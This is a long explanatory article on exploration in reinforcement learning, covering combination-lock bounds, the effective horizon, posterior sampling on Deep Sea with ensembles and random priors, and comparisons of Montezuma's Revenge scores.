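A *reset*, which restarts the environment from an intermediate state, can make the lock easier to open. If the agent can start at the last position, it needs at most two tries to find the last button. It can then start one position earlier and repeat this back to the beginning, using at most 2H tries in total.

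This works because the agent knows where it is starting. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) studies a learner that can restart from a random intermediate state but can't identify it, because practically every observation is new. Even if the restarts cover every state any policy can reach, within a factor of 4, and the learner has a list of policies that includes the best one, the number of episodes it needs may grow exponentially with H.

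Li's environment has four hidden tracks, and an episode that restarts in the first half begins on one of them at random. If any of the remaining presses is wrong, the learner receives ½ or 0 with equal probability, no matter which presses are wrong. Correcting one press improves the result on one track and worsens it on another, so the average stays at ¼ until the whole remaining sequence is right, and then rises to ½. Working backwards from the end fails because the learner gets no sign that it has found part of the answer.

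If the restarts also cover the possible results of any one action, exploration needs fewer attempts, but the number still grows exponentially with the square root of H. Ignoring constants, a 100-step task then needs about 2¹⁰ attempts instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Li's algorithm reaches this rate by dividing the episode into about √H blocks and learning them from last to first. It tries random actions within each block, which is feasible because the blocks are short, and errors can multiply only at the boundaries between blocks.

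These results deserve some caution. They come from a new preprint that only sketches its lower-bound proofs, and those bounds cover algorithms that make no random choices and must return a policy from the given list. Li also states that the results were obtained with GPT 5.6 Pro, a language model. The results don't affect an agent that recognises its states, since it could explore the untried actions.

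### Do worst-case bounds predict practice?

Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms explore more or less at random. They work in many games, even though the combination-lock calculation implies that they should often fail. Laidlaw and colleagues tested which theoretical measures predict when they work.

Researchers built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 environments from popular benchmarks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen games and 33 from small grid worlds. Actions have fixed results in all of them, and episodes last between 10 and 200 steps. The researchers listed every state of each environment, in some cases tens of millions, to compute the theoretical bounds exactly. They then trained a deep Q-network (DQN) and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, for 5 million steps on each environment. PPO found the best policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117, while neither found it in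 36.

In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can play optimally by always choosing the action that would give the highest average return if it played at random from then on. PPO solved 80 of these environments, but only 15 of the other 51.

The *effective horizon* extends this idea. Laidlaw and colleagues define it through a simple algorithm, GORP, which chooses the actions of an episode one at a time:

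1. From the current step, try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, play at random to the end of the episode, and repeat this m times.
3. Find the sequence with the highest average return, keep its first action and move on to the next step.

There are H rounds with Aᵏ sequences each, every sequence takes m episodes, and every episode has H steps. The total is H² · Aᵏ · m steps of play, which can also be written as H² · A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon is the smallest exponent that works:

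effective horizon = minimum over k of (k + log_A mₖ)

where mₖ is the number of random continuations needed for at least an even chance of finding the best policy. Roughly, it is the number of steps that the agent must search exhaustively, with random play covering the rest.

On the lock, a correct first press followed by random play succeeds with probability 2⁻⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾. GORP therefore needs about 2ᴴ⁻¹ continuations to distinguish the correct first press from a wrong one, and the effective horizon is about H. Searching further ahead doesn't help, because each extra step doubles the number of action sequences to test and halves the number of continuations each one needs.

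Suppose the lock stays the same, but the agent now receives one point at the end for each correct press before its first mistake. Once GORP knows the first few buttons, a correct next press always adds at least one point and a wrong one adds none, so GORP needs to try each button in only one episode. The effective horizon falls to 1, and GORP opens a 50-step lock in 100 episodes instead of about 10¹⁵. The reward still arrives only at the end, and the agent still needs no display.

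Laidlaw and colleagues compared each bound with the amount of training the algorithms needed. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean the bound ranked the environments by difficulty perfectly. It also gives the factor by which a typical bound missed PPO's actual result.

| Bound based on | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, about Aᴴ | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |
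| States × actions × steps | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 1.1 × 10⁵ |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 |

The bound based on the number of states applies to directed exploration, so it unsurprisingly ranks environments badly for agents that explore at random. The effective planning window, an older measure, is the number of steps ahead the agent must look, and it ignores all rewards beyond that point. DQN's results had a correlation of 0.77 with PPO's, and the effective horizon predicted PPO's results about as well.

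In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. Both algorithms solved this environment in under 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵.

The correlations leave out environments that an algorithm never solved, but the effective horizon also predicted fairly well whether PPO and DQN would succeed at all, with 86 percent accuracy for both. It was less good at predicting the effect of denser rewards. The researchers made 77 versions of the grid worlds with extra rewards for progress and predicted how much these would speed up learning. The correlation between the predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the older planning window did better, at 0.70.

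Computing the effective horizon also requires a complete table of the environment, so it is better for explaining results than for predicting them. It does not account for generalisation, where an agent applies what it learned in one state to similar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues leave random environments to future work.

The effective horizon depends on the policy that plays out the rest of the episode, and this policy need not be random. A policy that presses the correct button 90 percent of the time opens the 20-step lock in about one episode in eight, and the 50-step lock in about one in 194. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pretrained policies in 82 environments and report that the effective horizon predicted the change in training time well. Pretrained language models and guide policies learned from demonstrations reduce the exploration needed in the same way.

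## Deep Sea: exploring by acting on a sampled belief

An agent can open the combination lock quickly by heading for untried buttons, but this rule needs an exact record of every state and action. *Posterior sampling* leads to similar behaviour and also works with neural networks, which keep no such record. The agent samples one plausible version of the environment from its current beliefs and acts on it for a whole episode. The usual test is Deep Sea, a grid environment that *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses to compare exploration methods.

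### A lock that charges for the right moves

Deep Sea is a grid N cells wide and N cells deep. The agent starts in the top left corner, and each step moves it down one row and one column left or right. A chest lies in the bottom right corner. To open it, the agent has to move right at all N steps, because after a single move left it can't get back to the diagonal. The agent has two actions, and the one that moves it right varies from cell to cell, so repeating the same action doesn't work. Random play opens the chest once in 2ᴺ episodes, the same rate as on the lock.

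Unlike the lock, Deep Sea charges for correct moves. Each move right along the diagonal costs 0.01/N, while moving left is free. The chest contains either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, and its content stays the same in every episode. If it is treasure, the best policy earns 0.99. If it is a bomb, the best policy is to move left and earn 0. (Most later experiments leave out the bomb.)

This small penalty is enough to deter a short-sighted agent. Suppose the agent thinks treasure and bomb are equally likely and maximises its expected reward in the current episode. The chest is worth 0 on average and reaching it incurs a penalty of 0.01, so the agent moves left as soon as it knows how, and it may never open the chest. An agent that values information, but only what its next move reveals, fails too. Once it knows what the buttons do in the first cell, moving right from that cell reveals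 nothing new and still incurs a penalty.

Epsilon-greedy learning can do worse than random play. Suppose a Q-learning agent with ε = 0.1 on a 10 by 10 grid has learned the penalty for moving right in the first nine diagonal cells. It then moves right with probability 0.05 in each of those cells and 0.5 in the tenth, so it opens the chest in about one episode in a trillion. A random agent opens it in one episode in 1,024. The penalties act as a mildly deceptive reward because all the rewards the agent has received so far favor moving away from the chest.

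Osband and colleagues use the term *deep exploration* for methods that avoid this trap. With such a method, the agent will accept several losses in a row to reach a place where it can learn something.

### One model per episode

Posterior sampling starts from a belief, which is a probability distribution over the environments the agent might be in. The belief after the agent has taken its observations into account is the *posterior*. Each episode then has four steps:

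1. Draw one complete model of the environment from the posterior, including where each action leads and what it pays.
2. Work out the best policy for that model, as if it were certainly true.
3. Follow this policy until the episode ends.
4. Update the posterior with what happened.

William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for choices without delayed consequences, and Malcolm Strens brought it to reinforcement learning in 2000.

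Until the agent opens the chest in Deep Sea, half of its sampled models contain treasure and half contain a bomb. When the sampled model contains treasure, the agent moves right through the cells it knows, and in the first unfamiliar cell it presses whichever button moves right in the sampled model. Even if that guess is wrong, the agent learns what the buttons do in that cell. When the sampled model contains a bomb, the agent heads left, and the episode is mostly wasted. Osband and colleagues estimate that the agent learns the best policy within 2N episodes on average, or 100 episodes for N = 50.

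An optimistic agent, which assumes there is treasure until it learns otherwise, would need only about half as many episodes. But in large problems it is hard to work out the most favourable environment that still fits the data, and sampling one at random can take much less computation.

The agent has to keep its sampled model for the whole episode. Suppose it knows every button on a 20 by 20 grid and is unsure only about the chest. With one draw per episode, it opens the chest in half of all episodes. If it drew a new model before every move, it would have to draw one with treasure in the chest 20 times in a row, which happens in about one episode in a million. Redrawing at every step makes the number of episodes needed grow exponentially with the size of the grid, as random play does, and Osband and colleagues criticize a 1998 algorithm for this.

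### How uncertainty travels back to the start

A 3 by 3 grid is small enough to work through by hand. The agent knows what every button does but has never opened the chest, and each move right subtracts 0.01/3, or about 0.003, from its reward.

If the sampled model contains treasure, moving right in the corner is worth 1 − 0.003 = 0.997. Moving right in the middle cell incurs another 0.003 penalty and leads to the corner, so it is worth 0.993, and moving right in the start cell is worth 0.990. If the model contains a bomb, moving right in the corner is worth −1.003. The agent can still move left there for a reward of 0, so moving right in either of the two earlier cells is worth −0.003.

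| Value of moving right in | Model with treasure | Model with bomb | Model with an average chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner cell | 0.997 | −1.003 | −0.003 |
| Middle cell | 0.993 | −0.003 | −0.003 |
| Start cell | 0.990 | −0.003 | −0.003 |

Moving left is worth 0 in every cell. In the start cell, the value of moving right differs by 0.993 between the first two models, although the models differ only in the contents of a chest two moves away. Posterior sampling picks the treasure model half the time, which sends the agent right. Opening the chest rules out one of the two models.

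The last column shows what goes wrong when an agent averages its beliefs before planning. The chest is worth zero on average, so the agent has no incentive to reach it. The average of the two start values is higher, at 0.49, because an agent planning with a known bomb would leave the chest shut.

### Sampling values instead of models

Drawing and solving a complete model is practical only in small environments. *Randomized least-squares value iteration*, or RLSVI, which Zheng Wen introduced in 2014, draws a random value function directly. It does this by adding noise to the agent's own data:

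1. Copy every recorded transition and add a random number to its reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v.
2. Draw a random set of values from a prior, which is a normal distribution with mean θ̄ and variance λ.
3. Fit action values to the noisy data, working backwards over the H steps of an episode, with a penalty for straying from the values drawn in step 2.
4. Act greedily on the result for one episode, then repeat with fresh noise.

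For ordinary linear regression, fitting noisy data in this way gives an exact sample from the posterior. In reinforcement learning it is an approximation. If the agent keeps a separate table entry for each action in each state, the sampled value is

Q̃(s, a) = (n · m + k · θ̄) / (n + k) + w

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and m is the average of the reward plus the best sampled value in the next state. The constant k = v/λ acts like a number of imaginary observations in favour of the prior. The noise w has variance v/(n + k), so it shrinks as the agent gathers data.

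Osband and colleagues prove their main theorem with v = 3H² and k ≥ 3. With k = 3 and 20-step episodes, the noise has a standard deviation of 20 for an action the agent has never tried, 3.4 after 100 tries and 0.35 after 10,000. A rarely tried action therefore looks very good in some episodes. Because m includes the sampled value of the next state, a high sample for that action also raises the estimates of earlier actions that lead to its state, as the treasure did in the 3 by 3 grid.

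Step 3 has to use the same noise throughout the backward calculation. If the algorithm drew new noise at each stage, the value at the start would combine optimistic and pessimistic draws for the same distant action, which would tend to cancel out.

The theorem limits the agent's *regret*, which is the reward it loses relative to the best policy, added up over all episodes. With X states at each step and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected regret after L episodes is at most about

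H² · √(X · A · L)

The average loss per episode falls below ε after roughly H⁴ · X · A / ε² episodes. This is about H times the worst-case minimum that Darwiche Domingues and colleagues proved, although the two results measure slightly different things. The bound does not grow exponentially with episode length, and it grows only linearly with X, whereas learning every transition probability accurately would take on the order of X² samples.

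The assumptions are fairly restrictive. Rewards are 0 or 1, the agent uses a table, and the outcome probabilities of each action are drawn independently from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior over probabilities. The bound is an average over environments drawn this way, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular one. It also doesn't cover Deep Sea, which has small negative rewards and fixed transitions. The theorem sets the prior mean θ̄ to H, the highest return possible, so the proof relies on optimism as well as sampling. Osband and colleagues treat the result as a sanity check on an algorithm they designed for larger problems.

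### Ensembles of networks

Refitting a large neural network to fresh noise before every episode would be very slow. *Bootstrapped DQN*, which Osband and three co-authors introduced in 2016, trains several deep Q-networks side by side on different versions of the data. Before each episode, the agent picks one network at random and follows it greedily to the end. The ensemble takes the place of the posterior, and disagreement among its members takes the place of uncertainty. (The name comes from the statistical bootstrap, which resamples a dataset to estimate uncertainty, and not from the bootstrapping in Q-learning.)

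*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) explains why this can fail when rewards are sparse. In the paper's version, each transition has a 50 percent chance of entering each network's memory. If every transition so far has earned 0, every memory contains only zero rewards, and all the networks can fit their data by predicting 0 everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. They then make the same predictions, so picking one at random no longer produces any exploration. On Deep Sea, the data also include the penalties for moving right, so the networks all predict a slightly negative value for that move.

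The remedy is to pair each network fₖ with a second network pₖ that has random weights and never learns. The prediction is the sum of the two:

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + pₖ(s, a)

Training adjusts fₖ until its sum with the random network fits the data. Suppose the random network outputs 0.4 in a familiar state where the correct value is 0. The trained network learns to output −0.4 there, which cancels the random part. In an unfamiliar state, there are no data to make the two cancel. If the random network outputs 0.3 there and the trained one −0.1, their sum is 0.2, well above the total penalty of 0.01 for crossing the grid. An agent that acts on this sum heads for the unfamiliar state.

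To explore further, the agent only needs one network that predicts a high value for the next unfamiliar cell. Once the agent has visited that cell, the data correct the prediction, and another network may predict a high value for the cell after it. No network has to start with a good policy for the whole grid, which would be extremely unlikely.

A designer could also try to keep the networks different by penalising each one for moving away from its random initial weights. For linear models, this penalty and the added random networks both give exact posterior samples. On Deep Sea, however, the penalty hardly helped, while the added random networks made a large difference. Osband and colleagues (2018) suggest that a penalty on thousands of weights may do little to control the few action values the network outputs.

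### How learning time grows with the grid

The same paper tested grids from N = 5 to N = 60, using ensembles of 20 networks, five runs per setting and up to 500,000 episodes. Every ensemble clearly beat epsilon-greedy, but only the one with random prior networks kept solving large grids. Its learning time grew roughly as N³. The paper counted a grid as solved when average regret per episode fell to 0.9, a lenient criterion that corresponds to finding the treasure in about one episode in ten.

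The cubic growth is much worse than the 2N episodes of the idealised agent, which knew the grid's layout and where the chest was. A network starts without this knowledge, so its value estimates can be optimistic for any of the N² cells, and the agent has to visit many of them to find that they are empty.

O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, got further with an agent that doesn't sample at all. It trains a policy and a critic, and counts uncertainty as extra reward:

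adjusted reward = expected reward + σ² / 2τ

Here σ measures how uncertain the agent is about the outcome, and a smaller τ makes the agent more willing to take risks. The agent adjusts τ during training to limit its overall optimism. O'Donoghue estimated σ from the disagreement among ten reward predictors with random prior networks, so the agent still depends on the 2018 idea of random priors.

An ordinary actor-critic agent solved grids up to a depth of about 14 within 100,000 episodes. Adding a simple uncertainty bonus raised that depth to about 50. Bootstrapped DQN with ten networks learned small grids faster than O'Donoghue's agent because it replayed stored experience heavily, but it failed abruptly beyond a depth of about 50. O'Donoghue's agent solved grids up to a depth of 100, and its learning time grew roughly with the square of the depth. In a separate test at depth 250, it reached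 the goal within a million episodes in 99 of 100 runs.

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) returned to posterior sampling with a single network. Before each episode, the method generates 50 made-up transitions with random cells, random actions and rewards between 0 and 1. It trains the network on a randomly weighted mixture of real and made-up transitions, then freezes it until the episode ends. The weight on the real data grows with how far they depart from the network's predictions, so thousands of unrewarded moves don't overwhelm the made-up rewards.

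On a 20 by 20 grid, this agent learned the task in about 602 episodes, while an ensemble of 20 networks with random priors took about 5,210. Without the invented transitions, the agent failed in all ten runs, for the same reason that an ensemble without a prior fails. The full agent solved the 50 by 50 grid in about 1,925 episodes.

| Agent | Largest grid tested | Growth of learning time | Effect of doubling N |
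|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with random priors, Osband and colleagues (2018) | 60 | N³ | 8 times longer |
| Risk-seeking actor-critic, O'Donoghue | 250 | N² | 4 times longer |
| Single network with invented data, Vashishtha | 50 | N^1.45 | 2.7 times longer |

The growth rates are rough fits, and the three papers used different networks and criteria for success. Vashishtha's scaling test had six runs per grid size and used a larger network than the 2018 experiments. The method also drew its invented transitions from a list of all N² valid positions, so the network trained on promising rewards in cells that the agent had not yet visited. This advantage would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, such as in a video game, where nobody has a list of all possible screens.

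A different criticism is that posterior sampling explores too much. In large environments, an agent may run out of time while it is still checking possibilities that would gain it little. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Exploration*, proposes an agent that normally follows its best current plan and deviates from it only occasionally. It considers an exploratory action only if

expected improvement × surprisal ≥ λ

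where λ is now a fixed price for exploring. Surprisal is high for actions that the current plan would rarely choose, and the method caps it at a maximum. An action that is merely uncertain doesn't qualify unless it might also be a clear improvement.

This agent had lower regret than posterior sampling on a tabular version of Deep Sea with a budget of T = 1,000. Both used the same kind of posterior and the same planning code, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. The method uses a simpler estimate of expected improvement because the exact calculation is intractable when decisions have delayed consequences. Osband gives no general regret bound and notes that the fixed price can stop exploration too early in less favourable environments. The result is a reason to doubt that posterior sampling is the best use of a small budget, but it doesn't affect posterior sampling's guarantees for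 long runs.

### Outside the grid

An agent could solve Deep Sea with a table, so success there does not prove that a method needs or benefits from neural networks. In their 2018 paper, Osband and colleagues therefore tested a simulated pole on a cart. The pole starts hanging down, and the agent earns a reward only while the pole is upright, nearly still and close to the centre. The agent loses 0.1 in reward whenever it moves the cart, so doing nothing looks attractive, as in Deep Sea. Only the ensemble with random priors learned the task. An ensemble without priors, an ordinary deep Q-network and D4PG (then a leading algorithm for continuous control) never earned a positive reward.

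O'Donoghue objects that nobody knows how to reliably carry the performance of posterior sampling over to large networks, because sampling from the true posterior is intractable in all but the simplest cases. Some popular approximations fail badly. *Dropout*, for instance, switches off random parts of a network, and some researchers treat the resulting variation as uncertainty. The 2018 paper proves that this variation stays the same whether every observation appears once or a thousand times, so it can't show that the agent has learned more. Another common method fits a separate probability distribution to each value. In a simple example where one state always leads to another, this method assigns no uncertainty to the first state's value even when the second's is unknown. In Deep Sea, uncertainty about the chest would therefore never reach the starting state.

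An ensemble may explore well without an accurate posterior, as long as its networks disagree where data are missing and agree where data are plentiful. Random priors achieve this well enough on Deep Sea and the cart, but the evidence is mostly experimental because the proofs cover only tables and linear models. Even with an exact posterior, sampling would not be the best method everywhere. Osband and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 paper that much more efficient exploration is possible in some problems where information has a more complicated structure.

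A more practical objection is the amount of computation required. O'Donoghue's bootstrapped DQN needed a graphics processor to run efficiently and took much longer than the other agents. The networks can share most of their layers, though, and in the 2018 experiments the benefit of adding more networks levelled off fairly early. Vashishtha's single network needed about 5 seconds of processor time on the 20 by 20 grid, compared with 103 seconds for the ensemble.

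The evidence from difficult Atari games is much weaker. For Montezuma's Revenge, the 2018 team used an ensemble with shared image-processing layers, varied the strength of the random priors and averaged three runs per setting. They found that the priors could be critical to successful exploration. This supports their explanation of why ensembles stop exploring, but three runs per setting on one game provide little evidence of reliability. The experiment also did not make posterior sampling the standard approach to such games, and most researchers instead used bonuses for novelty or uncertainty.

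O'Donoghue's agent did better across 57 Atari games than a comparable actor-critic agent, which needed about 1.8 times as many frames to reach the same median score. But a median over 57 games can improve without any progress on the few hardest ones.

One likely reason for the gap is how the agent observes its environment. In the Deep Sea experiments, each cell has its own input to the network, so an unfamiliar cell is easy to distinguish from a familiar one. In an Atari game, almost every screen differs slightly from earlier ones. The networks' predictions have to differ for a new room but not for every new position of an enemy, and a random prior contains no information about which differences matter.

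A language model already has some of that knowledge. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), Dilip Arumugam and Thomas Griffiths had language models carry out the steps of posterior sampling in words. One model call updates a written description of the agent's beliefs, another draws a specific hypothesis from it, and a third chooses the actions that would be best if that hypothesis were true. This worked considerably better than earlier designs for language-model agents on text tasks that require careful exploration. But the regret bounds no longer apply, because nothing guarantees that the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule or draws hypotheses with the right probabilities.

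## Montezuma's Revenge: the game that defined the problem

Montezuma's Revenge, a game for the Atari 2600 console, became the best-known test of exploration in deep reinforcement learning. Unlike the combination lock and Deep Sea, which researchers designed to be hard to explore, it was made only to entertain people. The player steers Panama Joe through a pyramid of rooms full of traps and collects keys that open doors. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, called it perhaps the hardest Atari game in the standard research collection.

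### The route to the first key

The agent earns its first points by collecting a key in the first room. To reach it, the agent has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, jump to a raised platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. It then has to go back and use the key on one of two doors. It can lose a life if it makes a mistake on the way.

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) break the route to the key into five stages and multiply their probabilities. If random play completed each stage one time in ten, for example, it would reach the key in one attempt out of 100,000. They report that random actions earn a reward about once every half a million steps.

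A deep Q-network with epsilon-greedy exploration scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Agents usually choose an action every four frames, so this amounts to 50 million steps. At the rate Salimans and Chen give, a random player would reach the key about 100 times in that many steps. One likely reason for the difference is that an epsilon-greedy agent can reach a distant reward less often than a random player does, as in Deep Sea. Any rewards the agent did find would also make up a tiny share of its stored experience.

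The first level has 24 rooms, and Lintunen and Machado work out that the player must visit at least 15 of them to finish it. The player must also collect at least three of the four keys and keep two of them unused until the third-to-last room. Some rooms are dark unless the player has found a torch.

### Sorting the Atari games

Bellemare and colleagues sorted the Atari games by how hard they are to explore:

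| Group | What defines it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, played as intended | Epsilon-greedy exploration is enough for a high score | Boxing, Skiing |
| Easy, with a score exploit | Epsilon-greedy finds a high score that ignores the game's stated aim | Kung-Fu Master, Seaquest |
| Hard, dense reward | Epsilon-greedy is not enough, although rewards are frequent | Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert |
| Hard, sparse reward | Epsilon-greedy is not enough, and rewards are rare | Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Solaris, Venture |

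Skiing appears among the easy games because its difficulty lies in credit assignment, which this classification doesn't measure.

Bellemare and colleagues call the classification rough, and their own results show that a game can be a hard-exploration task for one algorithm but not for another. On Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, their deep Q-network with plain epsilon-greedy exploration averaged 30.6 points, slightly above the usual human reference of 29.6. A3C, a standard actor-critic agent, scored 0 on the same game. On Montezuma's Revenge both agents averaged less than 0.1 points, which helps explain why researchers came to treat it as the central case.

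### Paying the agent for novelty

Most attempts on the game added an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus for reaching something new. In a small environment, the agent could count its visits to each state and shrink the bonus as the count grows. Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so Bellemare and colleagues trained a model that assigns a probability to each screen, and derived a *pseudo-count* from how much one more viewing raises that probability. A large relative rise means the screen is unfamiliar. Their bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count, so it falls from 0.5 for an entirely new screen to about 0.05 at a count of 1 and 0.005 at a count of 100. *Random network distillation* (RND), from 2018, replaces the count with a prediction error. One network learns to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights, and its error is large on screens unlike those it has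 trained on.

After 50 million frames, a deep Q-network with a pseudo-count bonus had reached 15 rooms, compared with two for a network without it. The network with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, which was higher than any published result at the time.

The result also depended on a change to the learning update. Bellemare and colleagues mixed the one-step update with the whole return, which carries a late reward back to early actions much faster. This matters because an agent that reaches a distant room once still has to learn how to get back there. When they left out the whole return, the agent still explored far more than one without a bonus, but its value estimates became inaccurate and its performance soon fell.

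### Ten years of scores

Later researchers used larger networks, other kinds of bonus and, in some cases, no bonus at all. MEME is the successor to Agent57, the agent that eventually passed the human benchmark on Skiing. BYOL-Hindsight rewards the agent for errors in its predictions of the future and tries to ignore errors that come from chance. Go-Explore returns to saved game states and explores from there. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) introduced GowU, which searches with many copies of the game and moves failed copies to the most promising position found so far. Go-Explore and GowU both then train a policy from the best runs they found.

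The scores for RND, Go-Explore, MEME and BYOL-Hindsight below come from the comparison by Mhammedi and Cohan, who took them from the original papers.

| Year | Method | Average score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Deep Q-network | 0 | 200 million frames |
| 2016 | Pseudo-counts | 3,439 | Sticky actions; 100 million frames |
| 2018 | RND | 8,152 | Sticky actions |
| 2021 | Go-Explore without domain knowledge | 43,791 | Sticky actions for the final policy; resets and no randomness during exploration |
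| 2022 | MEME | 9,429 | Sticky actions |
| 2023 | BYOL-Hindsight | about 14,500 | Sticky actions; value read off a graph |
| 2026 | Wayfarer | 4,187 | Sticky actions; 200 million frames from a single copy of the game |
| 2026 | GowU | 196,312 | Sticky actions; resets during exploration; 15 to 20 billion frames to train the final policy |

The usual figure for an average human player is 4,753 points. Salimans and Chen recorded a game that scored 71,500 and noted that experts had reported scores more than ten times as high, or above 715,000. GowU's average is therefore about 41 times the average human score and little more than a quarter of the scores experts have reported.

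### Why the scores are hard to compare

Wayfarer's score of 4,187 in this table is about half that of RND eight years earlier, but Lintunen and Machado allowed it only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at normal speed, all from one copy of the game. Its score is clearly better than those of the other agents they list with the same number of frames. IQN, a strong relative of the deep Q-network, scored 0. Rainbow, which combines several improvements to the deep Q-network, averaged 40, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and collects data from several copies at once, averaged 1,829.

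GowU used roughly 100 times as many frames as Wayfarer. Each final policy learned from ten exploration runs of 400 million frames each, or 4 billion frames in total, and training the policy took another 15 to 20 billion. Mhammedi and Cohan point out that exploration took fewer frames than training the policy. By the end of exploration, the runs had already found routes worth 98,249 points on average.

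GowU and Go-Explore also depend on resets, which spare the agent from repeating a long and dangerous route each time it tries something new at the end. A robot in a real building can't be reset this way. The final policies play from the start without resets, so their scores are legitimate, but the two methods solved an easier exploration problem than RND or Wayfarer did.

Sticky actions make an even larger difference. The agent that Salimans and Chen trained from their recorded game scored 74,500 in the ordinary game, where the same actions always have the same results. With sticky actions, it averaged about 10,000. Human players also do worse when the controls are unreliable, though Salimans and Chen say, anecdotally, that the drop is smaller. A score from the ordinary game may partly measure how well an agent has memorised one route.

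Even small rules about how the game is run can change an agent's score in Montezuma's Revenge. Many experiments told the agent when it lost a life and treated each life as a separate episode. Bellemare and colleagues tested this with A3C and their novelty bonus under sticky actions. After 200 million frames, the agent averaged 142.5 points with the life signal and 1,127 without it. The signal helped in some other games, so a researcher who chose one rule for the whole collection could easily have concluded that the bonus barely worked on Montezuma's Revenge.

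Papers also differ in which number they report. One pseudo-count run consistently reached 6,600 points, almost twice the average of 3,439, and the comparison by Salimans and Chen lists only the higher figure. The ten GowU training runs ranged from 130,501 to 263,111. Wayfarer's five runs had a mean of 4,187, which is below the average human score, and a median of 5,108, which is above it. The two 2026 papers measure performance differently. Lintunen and Machado average the scores from the last tenth of training, while Mhammedi and Cohan pick the best saved version of each policy and test it on 500 new games.

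Domain knowledge is harder to quantify. It can mean telling the agent which room it is in or which objects matter. Mhammedi and Cohan describe their method as free of domain-specific knowledge and compare it with the version of Go-Explore that lacks such help. However, their search ends a run when the character loses a life, and it includes a detector for a specific bug in one room. The detector only removes unwanted points, so it probably doesn't inflate the score, but someone had to watch the game to write it.

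### Do the bonuses help in other games?

A rising score on one game could mean that exploration has improved in general, or that researchers have adapted their methods to that game. It could also come from better learning algorithms and longer training, which have little to do with the exploration bonus. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues separated these explanations in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) by giving every bonus to the same agent, Rainbow. They tested the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, on the seven hard games with sparse rewards, and on easier games.

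The recent bonuses did not perform significantly better than older ones on Montezuma's Revenge or the other hard games. On games where exploration is not a problem, they sometimes reduced the score and could do worse than epsilon-greedy. This suggests that much of the apparent progress up to then came from parts of the agents other than the bonuses. The finding applies to one learning algorithm, Rainbow, and a bonus that does little there might still help an agent designed around that bonus. The finding also predates MEME and BYOL-Hindsight.

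The 2016 results already contained signs of this. Bellemare and colleagues ran A3C with and without their bonus on 60 games. Without it, the agent failed to score 50 percent more than random play on 15 games, and with it on 10. That is real progress at the bottom of the range. But the effect varied enormously between games:

| Game | A3C | A3C with novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 47 | 5,476 |
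| Zaxxon | 121 | 7,956 |
| Freeway | 0 | 27 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.06 | 143 |
| Venture | 0 | 0 |
| Pitfall | −9 | −156 |
| H.E.R.O. | 32,613 | 15,077 |
| Up 'n Down | 34,363 | 8,706 |

Among the seven hard games with sparse rewards, scores improved much only in Freeway and Montezuma's Revenge. The bonus did help in Venture when Bellemare and colleagues combined it with a deep Q-network. In Pitfall, many actions lose points, so an agent that explores more may lose more points. In H.E.R.O. and Up 'n Down, ordinary exploration already worked, and the bonus may have drawn the agent away from scoring.

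Pitfall remained hard for years. RND scored 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge and −3 on Pitfall. MEME later reached 7,821 on Pitfall and BYOL-Hindsight about 16,200, so later bonuses transferred better, at least with the agents and budgets used in those papers. Wayfarer still averaged −3. GowU averaged 101,972 on Pitfall and 6,436 on Venture, well ahead of the other methods on both. GowU's search therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to Montezuma's Revenge, but it does depend on resets in all three games.

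### What people see in the first room

A new player usually forms a plan within seconds of seeing the first room, because people already know that ladders are for climbing, skulls are dangerous, and a key probably opens a door. None of this knowledge comes from the game's rewards. An agent that starts with random weights receives a grid of pixel values and has to learn that the ladder differs from the wall.

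In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on prior knowledge of the world when they play. They made versions of a sample game that hid different visual cues, so that players could no longer use this knowledge. With some of these cues gone, the time people needed to finish rose from 2 minutes to more than 20. General assumptions, such as the idea that a scene consists of objects or that things that look alike behave alike, mattered a great deal.

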